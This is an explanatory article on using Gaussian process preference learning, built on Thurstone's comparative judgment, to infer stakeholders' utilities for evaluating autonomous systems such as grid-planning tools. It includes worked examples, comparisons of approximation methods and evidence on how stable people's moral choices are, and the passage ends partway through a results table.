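# Modelling stakeholder preferences with Gaussian processes in AI safety evaluation

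## Why safety tests need a model of human judgment

Gaussian process preference learning is a statistical method that uses a person's choices between outcomes to estimate how much they value each one. It combines the psychology of paired comparisons, which dates from the 1920s, with a Bayesian technique for estimating unknown functions. It produces a numerical scale of value with error bars. Researchers who test autonomous systems use it because no instrument measures some of the properties they care about, such as fairness.

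Suppose that a planning system proposes two ways of placing small local generators, such as solar panels and batteries, on a regional power grid. The cheap plan costs $40 million and sends 30% of the new power to rural and poorly served districts. The rural plan costs $65 million and sends 70% there. A simulation of the network yields all four figures, but no measurement of the grid can show which plan is more acceptable. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* similarly notes that a low-cost strategy may leave disadvantaged neighbourhoods more exposed to outages than richer ones, and that a rural community and a data centre on the same grid may have very different priorities.

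Each plan is a *scenario*, written x, which is a numerical description of one setting in which evaluators test the system. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework that combines measured outcomes with learned preferences, describes a grid plan with 40 numbers. Twenty are yes-or-no entries that mark which sites get a generator, and the other twenty set limits on reactive power, the component of alternating-current power that holds voltages up.

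The *objective metrics*, written y, are the measured outcomes of a scenario. On this grid they are cost, service to priority districts, resilience (whether voltages stay within safe limits under disturbance) and the evenness of voltage across the network, which Parashar and colleagues call "fairness". This last measure is useful, but a plan could keep every voltage equal and still put all its generators in wealthy suburbs, which the districts left out would be unlikely to consider fair.

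A *stakeholder* is a person or group affected by the system under test, or responsible for it, whose judgments count in the evaluation. Here the stakeholders are rural residents, the owner of the data centre and the company that pays for the generators. The *utility*, written h(y), is an unobserved score of how good a stakeholder finds an outcome y, which evaluators have to infer from choices. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) gives the standard definition: h represents a person's preferences if the person prefers y to y′ exactly when h(y) > h(y′). For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists whenever the preferences meet two conditions. The person never prefers both y to y′ and y′ to y, and if they prefer y to y′, then any third outcome is worse than y, better than y′, or both. The definition fixes only the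 order of the utilities, so doubling or cubing all of them leaves the preferences unchanged, and a utility of 10 does not mean "twice as good" as a utility of 5.

To use a weighted sum of the four metrics instead of a model of human judgment, an engineer would need to know the weights. But stakeholders disagree about how many million dollars a given gain in rural service is worth, so an engineer who chooses the weights is deciding that question for them. A sum may also be the wrong form, since a resident may care a great deal about the first improvement in service and little about the tenth.

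### Comparing instead of scoring

A *pairwise comparison* asks which of two outcomes is preferable, so the answer doesn't depend on a rating scale. Asking people to rate each outcome from 0 to 100 is a more direct way to learn their utilities, but they use such scales differently. Two residents who value a plan equally may rate it 70 and 50, and the same resident may grade more harshly in the afternoon.

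The theory behind it is old. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the observation that people who compare the same two things on different occasions do not always give the same answer. He concluded that each object produces an impression that fluctuates around a most common value, its scale value S, with a spread that he named the discriminal dispersion, σ. A person prefers object 1 to object 2 on a given occasion if the impression of object 1 happens to be the higher. This gives the law

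S₁ − S₂ = z₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations, and z₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of occasions on which object 1 wins. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the fluctuations are independent and all the spreads are equal. Write h for the scale value and λ for the common spread, and the chance of choosing y over y′ becomes

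P(y over y′) = Φ( (h(y) − h(y′)) / (√2 λ) )

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a resident values the two grid plans equally, the formula gives 50%. A gap of one λ gives 76%, and a gap of two gives 92%.

A judge's inconsistency is useful because how often they change their mind about two plans indicates how far apart the plans are in their judgment. A perfectly consistent judge would reveal only the order of the plans. The distance is measured in units of the judge's own noise. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, called this unit "frankly subjective" but noted that the method still allows formal checks of internal consistency. For example, if plan A beats plan B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, A must beat C about 92% of the time for a single scale to fit the judge.

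Thurstone framed his law of comparative judgment for one observer who judges the same pairs many times. To apply it to many people who each judge a pair once, he had to assume that their impressions also follow a normal curve. He thought this assumption safe unless the group "is split in some curious way with prejudices". A group made up of rural residents and data-centre owners might well be split in this way.

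The main alternative formula replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h(y) − h(y′)) / λ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Zermelo documented it in 1928, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the psychologist Luce later linked it to an axiom about choice. Benavoli and Azzimonti trace the difference between this model and Thurstone's to the assumed noise. Normal noise on each utility leads to Thurstone's formula, while Gumbel noise, which has a skewed distribution, leads to Bradley and Terry's. The two curves have nearly the same shape once λ is rescaled to match, but the logistic one gives a somewhat higher chance of preferring the lower-utility outcome when the utilities are far apart.

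To test whether people compare better than they score, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each experiment had 100 people, randomly assigned to either compare or score. The researchers converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, then counted the mistakes in both groups.

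| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
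| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in every task. This is a little surprising, because comparisons can be derived from scores, so scores should contain at least as much information. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by first scoring each, and that having to give a number adds noise.

For a question like fairness, however, the last two rows are the relevant ones, because search relevance and taglines have no correct answer. "Error" there means only that people disagreed with one another, and the advantage of comparing shrinks to five points and two points. A comparison also yields only one bit, while a score can take a hundred values. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a theoretical condition for choosing between them: comparisons give the smaller worst-case error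 when their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores, and the threshold does not depend on how many items or answers there are. Shah and colleagues recommend running a small pilot on items whose true values are known to find out which side of the threshold a task falls on, but nobody can do this for acceptability, because there are no known true values to check against.

The choice of format also affects the results. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reports stronger statistical evidence that direct comparisons differ from converted scores in the more subjective tasks. The evidence that comparisons are more accurate comes largely from tasks like judging circles and distances, so the case for asking stakeholders to compare rests mostly on speed and on avoiding the calibration problem.

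### Gaussian processes

Thurstone's procedure assigns values only to specimens that people have judged. That was adequate for a fixed set of handwriting samples. On the grid, twenty possible sites allow 1,048,576 placements before anyone sets a power limit, and even a shortlist of 50 plans has 1,225 pairs to compare. Evaluators need a function that estimates values for plans nobody has judged, and some indication of where those estimates are uncertain.

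A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. An ordinary normal distribution describes the plausible values of one unknown number, and a GP describes the plausible shapes of an unknown curve. Formally, for any finite list of inputs, the values of the function at those inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients determine it: a mean, which modellers usually set to zero after centring their data, and a *kernel*, the function that sets how strongly the values at two points should resemble each other. A popular kernel is the squared exponential,

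k(x, x′) = a² exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² )

in which a controls how far the curve strays from its mean and ℓ, the length scale, controls how quickly the resemblance fades with distance. At two nearly equal inputs the function has nearly equal values. At inputs many length scales apart, in the phrase of Ebden (2008), in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, the points "cannot 'see' each other".

Before any measurement, this distribution is the *prior*: an infinite family of smooth curves scattered around zero. Each measurement makes the curves that pass far from it improbable. The distribution that results is the *posterior*, which expresses what the model supports after the data are in. When the measurements carry normal noise of variance σ², the posterior has an exact formula. At a new point x₀,

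mean = k₀ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k₀

Here y is the list of measured values, K is the matrix of kernel values between every pair of measured inputs, k₀ is the list of kernel values between the new point and each measured input, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the measurements.

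A case with two measurements can be checked by hand. Let x be the megawatts of generation at one rural junction and y the resilience of the plan, on a scale where an average plan scores 0. Set a = 1, ℓ = 1 and σ² = 0.1. Evaluators simulate a plan with no generation there, which scores −0.5, and a plan with 2 MW, which scores 1.0. The matrix K + σ²I has 1.1 on its diagonal and e⁻² ≈ 0.135 elsewhere. An untried plan with 1 MW is 1 MW from each simulated plan, so both entries of k₀ equal e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607. For this plan, the mean is 0.607 × (−0.5 + 1.0) / 1.235 ≈ 0.25, and the variance is 1 − 2 × 0.607² / 1.235 ≈ 0.40.

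| Generation at the junction | Mean | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MW (already simulated) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.31 to 1.49 |
| 1 MW (between the two) | 0.25 | 0.40 | −1.00 to 1.49 |
| 5 MW (far from both) | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.95 to 1.97 |

At 5 MW the estimate falls back to almost zero, although resilience rose between the two measurements. The mean returns to the prior because there is no measurement nearby, so the drop is not evidence that extra generation does harm. A reader who looked at the mean without the variance would be badly misled.

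Wang (2020) notes in *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Processes Regression* that the variance formula does not include the measured values y. If the kernel settings are fixed, evaluators can therefore calculate, before running a test, how much it would reduce their uncertainty.

Every answer about a grid plan takes a simulation and some of a stakeholder's patience, so the number of answers is limited. Parashar told MIT News that people who see hundreds or thousands of scenarios tire and become inconsistent. A GP suits this situation because it has few settings to tune. With the four grid metrics as inputs, a squared exponential kernel needs six numbers, which are a length scale for each metric, an amplitude and a noise level. A neural network would have thousands. Benavoli and Azzimonti add that the model's complexity grows with the data, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether the utility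 is a straight line or has several peaks.

The result still depends heavily on those six numbers. Ebden warns that choosing them carelessly produces "nonsense", and the usual approach is to pick the values that make the observed data most probable. A few dozen answers may not be enough to estimate them well, and error bars computed from a single best setting don't include that uncertainty.

The method requires a lot of computation on large datasets. Applying the formulas to n data points means inverting a matrix with n rows and n columns, and the work grows with the cube of n, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much work. This is trivial for 50 answers but prohibitive for 50,000, so modellers use approximations that summarise large datasets with a smaller set of m representative points, which reduces the work from order n³ to order nm². Parashar and colleagues estimate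 that their own approximation is practical for up to tens of thousands of observations.

### The demand for ethical benchmarks

Most official guidance on trustworthy AI names values without explaining how to measure them. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups risk management under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Parashar and colleagues find it helpful as a set of heuristics but too abstract for testing an actual system.

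DARPA, the US military's research agency, has made the most explicit request for numbers. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks for benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. The programme concentrates on autonomous weapons, which DARPA regards as the hardest case, but it funds no weapons or control algorithms. Over two twelve-month phases, contractors must break the Defense Department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable) into quantities that testers can observe, such as estimated collateral damage or the ability to disengage.

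The targets are also numerical. By the end of the first phase, a benchmark should be able to evaluate 80% of test cases and return the correct level in 68% of repeated trials. By the end of the second, it should reach 95% on both. This assumes that somebody can say what the correct level is, and no simulator supplies that for a principle like "equitable". DARPA also asks bidders to discuss how they will weight the different scales when they combine them into a score, which is the same problem the grid engineer faces, but with higher stakes.

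In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". One contract went to a team that Saab leads with MIT, the two institutions behind SEED-SET. The SEED-SET paper acknowledges DARPA funding but does not name a programme.

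## How a Gaussian process learns a utility from choices

The regression formulas for a Gaussian process need a measured value at every tested point, but a stakeholder never supplies one. When a rural resident picks the rural grid plan over the other, evaluators learn only which plan the resident chose. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, showed how to fit a GP to such choices. They kept Thurstone's account of how a person chooses, but replaced his separate scale value for each object with a function over all possible outcomes.

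### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The data are a list of comparisons among n distinct outcomes. The prior on their utilities is a zero-mean GP. With h for the whole list of utilities and K for the matrix of kernel values, it reads

p(h) ∝ exp( −½ hᵀ K⁻¹ h )

Under this prior no plan starts ahead of another.

The likelihood is Thurstone's Case V, with independent normal noise of standard deviation λ on each utility. A choice of y₁ over y₂ has probability Φ(z), where

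z = (h(y₁) − h(y₂)) / (√2 λ)

Statisticians call this the probit likelihood. The probability of the full list of answers is the product of one such factor per comparison, and Bayes' rule multiplies that product by the prior:

p(h | answers) ∝ exp( −½ hᵀ K⁻¹ h ) × Φ(z₁) × Φ(z₂) × … × Φ(z_N)

In ordinary regression, each measurement contributes a bell-shaped factor, and a product of bell curves is another bell curve, so the posterior mean and variance have exact formulas. Each answer about a preference instead contributes a factor of Φ, which is S-shaped. This factor reduces the weight of utilities that contradict the answer and barely changes the weight of those that strongly agree with it, so the posterior is skewed and no longer Gaussian. Most of the technical work since 2005 has dealt with this skewed distribution.

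Multiplying the factors together also assumes that the noise is independent across comparisons. Benavoli and Azzimonti tested the standard model on data that break this assumption. In their example, Alice has preferences over home temperatures. They gave each temperature one fixed disturbance and generated 80 comparisons from the disturbed values. The model fitted the disturbances as if they were part of Alice's preferences, and its error bars were too narrow. The same problem would arise if a resident misread the cost of one plan and then compared that plan with ten others. The remedy is to give each outcome its own noise term, shared by all comparisons that include that outcome.

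The model allows for contradictory answers, since any list of choices has a nonzero probability under the probit formula. But it cannot represent a stable cycle, in which someone really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* generalises the model to include such cycles.

### One comparison by hand

Let A be the rural plan and B the cheap one. Their utilities each have prior variance 1, the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.5, and the noise in the resident's choices is λ = 0.5. The resident chooses A.

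The answer depends on the utilities only through their difference, D = h(A) − h(B), which has prior mean zero and prior variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The resident acted on a noisy version of this difference, V = D + noise. The noise has variance 2λ² = 0.5, so V has variance 1.5.

Choosing A means V was positive. A zero-mean normal variable known to be positive averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 times its standard deviation, so V averages 0.798 × √1.5 ≈ 0.977. On average, D contributes 1/1.5 of V and noise contributes the rest. The exact posterior mean of D is therefore 0.977 / 1.5 ≈ 0.65, and the variance of D falls from 1 to about 0.58.

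Few posteriors are this easy, because the trick needs a single comparison. Chu and Ghahramani use the *Laplace approximation*, which finds the peak of the posterior and fits a normal curve there. The peak is the list of utilities that minimises

S(h) = −ln Φ(z₁) − … − ln Φ(z_N) + ½ hᵀ K⁻¹ h

They prove that this function is convex, so it has no false valleys in which a search could get stuck. In the example it reduces to −ln Φ(√2 D) + D²/2, and the slope is zero where

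D = √2 φ(√2 D) / Φ(√2 D)

with φ the normal density. Try D = 0.54. Then √2 D is 0.764, φ is 0.298 and Φ is 0.777, so the right-hand side comes to 0.542. The mode is about 0.54, noticeably below the mean of 0.65, because the posterior has a longer tail on the right.

The approximate variance is the inverse of the curvature at the mode. The prior contributes 1 to this curvature, and the answer contributes 2(r² + zr), where z = 0.765 at the mode and r = φ(z)/Φ(z) = 0.383. The answer's contribution is therefore 0.88, and the approximate variance is 1/1.88 ≈ 0.53.

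To predict a new choice between outcomes r and s, the method uses

P(r over s) = Φ( (μᵣ − μₛ) / √(2λ² + v) )

where μ is the approximate posterior mean of each utility and v is the posterior variance of their difference. If evaluators put A and B to the same resident again, this gives Φ(0.54 / √1.03), or about 70%. The exact figure is available here too. The noisy differences on the two occasions have a correlation of 1/1.5 = 2/3, and a standard result for correlated normal variables gives ½ + arcsin(2/3)/π ≈ 73%. One answer has moved the prediction from 50% to 73%. It doesn't go higher because the resident's noise is large compared with the gap one would expect between two plans.

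Nobody has judged a third plan, C. Its utility has variance 1 and correlates 0.8 with A's and 0.4 with B's. The covariance between h(C) and D is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so h(C) rises by 0.4 for every unit of D, and its posterior mean is 0.4 × 0.65 ≈ 0.26. By the same rule, the posterior means of h(A) and h(B) move to 0.33 and −0.33. The exact chance that the resident would choose C over B is now 69%, and the chance of C over A is 47%. The variance of h(C) has fallen only from 1 to 0.93, so the estimate is still very uncertain.

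Benavoli and Azzimonti give the general rule behind this arithmetic. The prior covariance between two differences, h(y₁) − h(y₂) and h(y₃) − h(y₄), is

k(y₁, y₃) + k(y₂, y₄) − k(y₁, y₄) − k(y₂, y₃)

This "preference kernel" turns learning a utility into a classification problem in which each input is a pair of outcomes, so existing GP classification software can handle it.

### Fitting the kernel and the noise

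The calculation took the correlations and λ as given, but in practice evaluators have to estimate them from the same answers. Chu and Ghahramani choose the settings that maximise the *evidence*, which is the probability of the observed answers averaged over every utility function the prior allows. The Laplace approximation supplies a formula:

evidence ≈ exp(−S) × |I + KΛ|^(−1/2)

Here S is evaluated at the mode, and Λ is the matrix of second derivatives that the answers contribute. A computer can then use the gradient of the evidence to search for its maximum. Because the evidence may have several local maxima, the paper recommends starting from several points and keeping the best result.

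A single comparison provides no information about the kernel or noise settings. By symmetry, A and B were equally likely to win, so the exact evidence is ½ under any settings. The settings can be inferred only from patterns across many answers, such as whether a resident who prefers one high-service plan also prefers similar plans.

If each metric has its own length scale, a very long one means that the metric hardly affects the utility, so the fit also indicates which metrics matter to the stakeholder. These extra settings have a price when answers are scarce, as the test results show. Chu and Ghahramani compared their method with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on five public datasets, with 20,000 test comparisons each and 20 repetitions:

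| Dataset | Training comparisons | Inputs | Error, support vector machine | Error, GP with one length scale | Error, GP with one per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.4% | 17.8% | 18.3% |
| Machine CPU | 500 | 6 | 15.3% | 12.1% | 12.9% |
| Boston Housing | 700 | 13 | 13.3% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.8% | 17.3% | 17.4% |

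The GP with one length scale did significantly better than the classifier on the triazine, CPU and abalone data. Separate length scales clearly helped only on the housing data, and with 100 comparisons and 27 inputs they may have made the results worse.

The researchers derived each of these comparisons from a measured number, such as a house price, rather than from a person's judgment, so every answer was correct and the target was a physical or economic quantity. Data from people are rarer. *DT-PBO* (2025), a paper mainly about a tree-based alternative to GPs, also tested an ordinary GP on a dataset in which each participant ranked ten kinds of sushi. After training on 80% of a participant's data, the GP predicted the remaining comparisons with about 90% accuracy. This is encouraging, but people's tastes in sushi are probably more settled than their views on who should get electricity first.

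The number of answers needed depends on the shape of the utility. Alice's utility for temperature has three peaks, one each for exercise, work and rest. After 19 comparisons, Benavoli and Azzimonti's model was too uncertain to show whether she preferred 20°C or 18°C. None of the questions had included 18°C. After 40 comparisons, the model gave a probability close to 1 that she preferred 20°C, which was correct. Alice's utility has one input, while the utility for the grid plans has four.

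### Approximating the posterior

In the worked example, the Laplace approximation lost three percentage points, which hardly matters, but it does much worse with a more consistent judge. The table repeats the calculation with λ = 0.05 and adds *expectation propagation*. This method replaces the S-shaped factors, one at a time, with bell-shaped ones that give the same mean and variance as the true factor would.

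| After one choice of A over B | Exact | Expectation propagation | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5: estimated gap in utility | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| λ = 0.5: chance that A wins again | 73.2% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| λ = 0.05: estimated gap in utility | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| λ = 0.05: chance that A wins again | 96.8% | 90.4% | 69.5% |

An answer from a judge with almost no noise rules out nearly every negative value of D. This leaves roughly the right half of a bell curve, with its peak close to zero and its mean at 0.80. The Laplace approximation centres a normal curve on the peak, so its estimate of D stays close to zero, as it would if the judge were unreliable. Expectation propagation gets the mean right but still uses a symmetric curve, which puts some probability on the negative values that the answer ruled out.

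Experiments with more data support this. For classification, *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) found that expectation propagation usually covers the true posterior better than Laplace. For preferences, *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) compared Laplace with the exact posterior on a one-dimensional function, using the same kernel settings for both. At one point examined, Laplace heavily underestimated both the mean and the range of plausible values. With 45 comparisons among 25 points, *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) found that neither Laplace nor expectation propagation was accurate, and attributed the errors to the strong skew of the true posterior.

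An error at the judged outcomes also carries over to unjudged ones. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error in predicting a new outcome is the gap between posterior mean and mode at the judged outcomes, multiplied by the same kernel weights used to make the prediction. For plan C, the Laplace approximation gives 0.4 × 0.54 ≈ 0.22 instead of 0.26, but the order of the three plans is still right. Rankings are therefore less affected than error bars, but evaluators use the error bars to decide which question to ask next.

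The exact posterior is a *skew Gaussian process*, a generalisation of the GP with extra parameters for asymmetry. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a way to sample from it that follows the same steps as the hand calculation, on a larger scale. A computer draws one noisy difference V per comparison, with all the differences constrained to agree with the answers, and then draws the utilities given those differences from an ordinary normal distribution.

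Only the first step is hard, because randomly drawn differences will almost never satisfy dozens of conditions at once. The sampler therefore starts from a point that does satisfy them. It draws a second point without the conditions, passes an ellipse through both, calculates which part of the ellipse meets every condition, and picks its next point from that part, so it never has to reject a draw. The result is more accurate than any symmetric approximation, but it relies on the probit likelihood, because the logistic formula of Bradley and Terry has no equivalent closed form.

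"Exact" applies only once the kernel and the noise are fixed. To choose them, Benavoli and Azzimonti still use the Laplace formula for the evidence, which has its own bias. With one comparison, the true evidence is 0.50 at any noise level, but the Laplace formula gives 0.49 at λ = 0.5 and 0.35 at λ = 0.05. In this small case, at least, the formula would wrongly favour the higher noise level, which treats the judge as less consistent.

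Sampling is also slow. In the timing tests of *DT-PBO*, a run of 200 questions about a six-dimensional function took about 7 minutes with a Laplace-based GP and 73 minutes with a skew GP, including the time spent choosing the questions. The skew GP re-estimated its length scales only every tenth question, so the real difference is larger. One reason is that the sampler needs a dimension for every comparison, while the Laplace method works with a matrix that has one row per distinct outcome. Chu and Ghahramani found that the Laplace method's running time was almost independent of the number of comparisons.

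For large datasets, modellers use *sparse variational* GPs. *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes* (Yang and Klabjan, 2018) explains that the method adds variables called inducing points, which are the unknown function's values at a small set of m inputs. The computer adjusts a normal distribution over these values until it is as close as possible to the true posterior, then predicts everything else from them. Computation scales with nm² instead of n³, a 2,500-fold reduction for n = 5,000 outcomes and m = 100 inducing points. But the approximation is again symmetric, and too few inducing points will smooth away real detail.

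For a panel of residents who answer 50 questions each, there is little reason to accept the errors of the Laplace approximation, since a more accurate method takes only a few minutes of computing, which is little compared with an hour of people's time. A faster method is easier to justify when the model has to be refitted after every answer while someone waits, or when there are thousands of answers.

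### The missing zero and the missing scale

The likelihood depends only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility leaves it unchanged, and more computing cannot recover the overall level of utility from the answers. In the worked example, the average of h(A) and h(B) had a variance of 0.75 both before and after the resident answered. This is why the variance of h(A) alone fell only from 1 to 0.89, while the variance of h(A) − h(B) fell from 1 to 0.58. An error bar on a single utility mixes real uncertainty about the stakeholder with uncertainty about an arbitrary baseline, so evaluators should look at error bars on differences instead. *DT-PBO* removes the surplus variance by requiring its estimated utilities to add up to zero, which leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

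Comparisons don't show where acceptable outcomes begin, which is a serious limitation for safety testing. A utility of zero is the average assumed in the prior, so a positive utility doesn't mean that an outcome is acceptable. If the rural residents found every plan intolerable, their comparisons could still produce the same utilities as if they welcomed every plan. To find the boundary, evaluators would have to ask a different question, such as whether a resident would accept a given plan, or include a reference outcome whose acceptability everyone already agrees on.

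Choices don't determine the scale of the utilities either. Multiplying every utility and the noise λ by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. With a prior variance of 4 and λ = 1, the worked example would give a gap of 1.30 instead of 0.65, but the chance that A wins again would still be 73%. *DT-PBO* proves that only the ratio of noise variance to prior variance affects the fit. It sets this ratio to 1/4, the same value as in the worked example, and reports that results changed little over a wide range of ratios. If a judge makes no errors, there is no noise to set the scale, so Benavoli and Azzimonti fix the prior variance at 1.

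Menn and colleagues point out that the scale of their fitted utility shifts each time they refit the model, so a score of 1.2 on Monday and 1.5 on Friday may describe the same opinion. The gaps between scores also depend on the assumption that λ is constant. If a resident studies expensive plans carefully and skims cheap ones, their answers about the expensive plans will be steadier, and the fitted utility will show that steadiness as a larger gap in value. And since each person's utility is measured against their own noise, adding two people's utilities has no obvious meaning without further assumptions.

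### Sharp thresholds and many dimensions

The kernel also introduces assumptions. Functions drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel are perfectly smooth, but some human judgments aren't. Suppose a resident considers any plan whose voltage drops below the legal limit far worse than any plan that stays above it. If the prior variance is 1, two plans on either side of the limit and a tenth of a length scale apart have utilities with a correlation of 0.995, so the difference between them has a prior standard deviation of only 0.1. A real drop of 2 units would be twenty standard deviations from the prior mean.

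The fit can spread the drop over a wide band, so that plans just below the limit look nearly as good as plans just above it. Or it can shorten the length scale until the drop fits, but then each answer gives little information about any plan with a different voltage. The first error is more worrying in a safety test because it overrates plans that barely fail.

A decision tree can represent a sudden jump in utility. *DT-PBO* splits the outcomes at a threshold on one metric, splits each part again, and gives every final group, or leaf, a single utility. To choose a split, it counts the comparisons in which the winner lies above a candidate threshold and the loser below, subtracts those in which the reverse happens, and divides by the total number of comparisons. A threshold that separates all winners from all losers scores 1, and an irrelevant one scores close to 0. Once the tree is built,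 the method uses the same probit likelihood and Laplace approximation as before to estimate a utility and an error bar for each leaf.

The researchers compared the tree with a Laplace-based GP and a skew GP on eight standard mathematical functions. Each function's values determined the answers to comparisons, without noise, and each method had 20 initial comparisons and 200 further questions to find the function's highest point. The ruggedness score measures how sharply the function bends.

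| Function | Inputs | Ruggedness | Tree's result against the GPs | Time: tree | Time: GP | Time: skew GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Jong | 2 | 1,162 | Better | 16 s | 195 s | 1,091 s |
| Hölder | 2 | 703 | Better | 17 s | 96 s | 1,252 s |
| Michalewicz | 5 | 489 | Similar | 11 s | 395 s | 2,870 s |
| Levy | 2 | 259 | Similar | 14 s | 274 s | 1,346 s |
| Schwefel | 5 | 231 | Better | 12 s | 271 s | 2,086 s |
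| Branin | 2 | 24 | Similar | 15 s | 247 s | 1,194 s |
| Rosenbrock | 5 | 11 | Worse | 12 s | 308 s | 2,461 s |
| Hartmann | 6 | 8 | Worse | 11 s | 436 s | 4,371 s |

The tree beat the GPs on three of the five most rugged functions and lost to them on the two smoothest. Giving the GPs rougher kernels did not close the gap on the functions where the tree was ahead. On the sushi data, the tree reached 89% accuracy and the GP reached 90%.

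A tree is also easier to check, because it provides a list of reasons that a GP does not. In a second study with real judgments, clinical experts had compared pairs of synthetic patient messages by urgency. A language model extracted features from the messages, and a tree trained on those features reached 70% accuracy on new messages, compared with 65% for the language model alone. Anyone can see that the tree puts wheezing and chest pain near the top, so a clinician who disagrees can object.

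The tree handles trade-offs poorly because each split tests a single metric. If a resident would pay another $2 million for every extra percentage point of rural service, their preferences have a diagonal boundary, which the tree can only approximate with many small steps. On smooth functions, it performed worse than the GPs once there were more than about seven or eight inputs. The tree is probably the better model for a stakeholder with a few hard limits, and the GP for one who trades one metric off against another. Many people have hard limits and also make trade-offs, and a *deep* GP, which Yang and Klabjan use for choices between airline itineraries, is a possible compromise. It feeds the output of one GP into another, so the function can change quickly in one region and slowly elsewhere, but its posterior is even harder to compute than an ordinary GP's.

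Adding more inputs causes a different problem, because outcomes get farther apart. If outcomes are placed at random in a box with sides of length 1 and the length scale is 0.5, two outcomes at a typical distance have a correlation of about 0.26 with 4 inputs. With 40 inputs the correlation is below 0.000002, so an answer about one outcome gives practically no information about the other. This is a good reason to define a stakeholder's utility over the four grid metrics rather than the 40 numbers that describe a plan.

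When the number of inputs can't be reduced, Menn and colleagues search near the best outcome found so far instead of trying to learn the whole function. Their most robust method keeps a box, called a trust region, around the current favourite. The box grows after several new candidates in a row beat the favourite and shrinks after several in a row fail to. Another method estimates the slope and curvature of the utility around the favourite and moves towards higher utility.

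In their tests on functions with 6 to 96 inputs, these local methods did best on functions with many inputs and steep peaks. They helped less on very smooth functions, where they sometimes got stuck on a minor peak. The researchers also tuned the controllers of two simulated walking robots, one with 33 parameters and the other with 102, and the trust-region method gave the best final result on both. It started from the best of a batch of random trials, and the purely local methods were less reliable without such a start.

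All of these judges were simulated. With ten rounds per input, the larger robot took 1,020 rounds after its initial trials, far more than a resident would sit through. A local search also learns the utility accurately only around the best outcome. This suits someone tuning a controller, but an evaluator looking for failures needs the model to be accurate about bad outcomes too.

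## How people's answers vary, and how the model can allow for it

A simulated judge makes only the errors its programmer builds in, usually the symmetric noise of the probit formula. Some of the best evidence on how real people's answers vary comes from medicine. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some questions up to twenty times over two weeks.

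### Asking the same question again

Each question described two fictional patients who both needed the only available kidney. In Study One the descriptions covered decades of life gained, child dependents, drinking and past crimes. In Study Two they covered years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, capacity for work and obesity. The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and asked each to complete ten sessions of 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make repeats harder to recognise.

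Many participants did not finish. The analysis covers the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who gave at least 300 answers, and excludes any session in which someone failed an attention check.

A participant's stability on a comparison is the share of occasions on which they gave their more frequent answer, so it lies between 50% and 100%. The researchers designed three of the six comparisons to have an obvious answer and three to divide people. Study Two gave these results:

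| Comparison | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability | Standard deviation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 3.8% |
| Obvious 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 1.7% |
| Obvious 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 1.9% |
| Divisive 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 14.1% |
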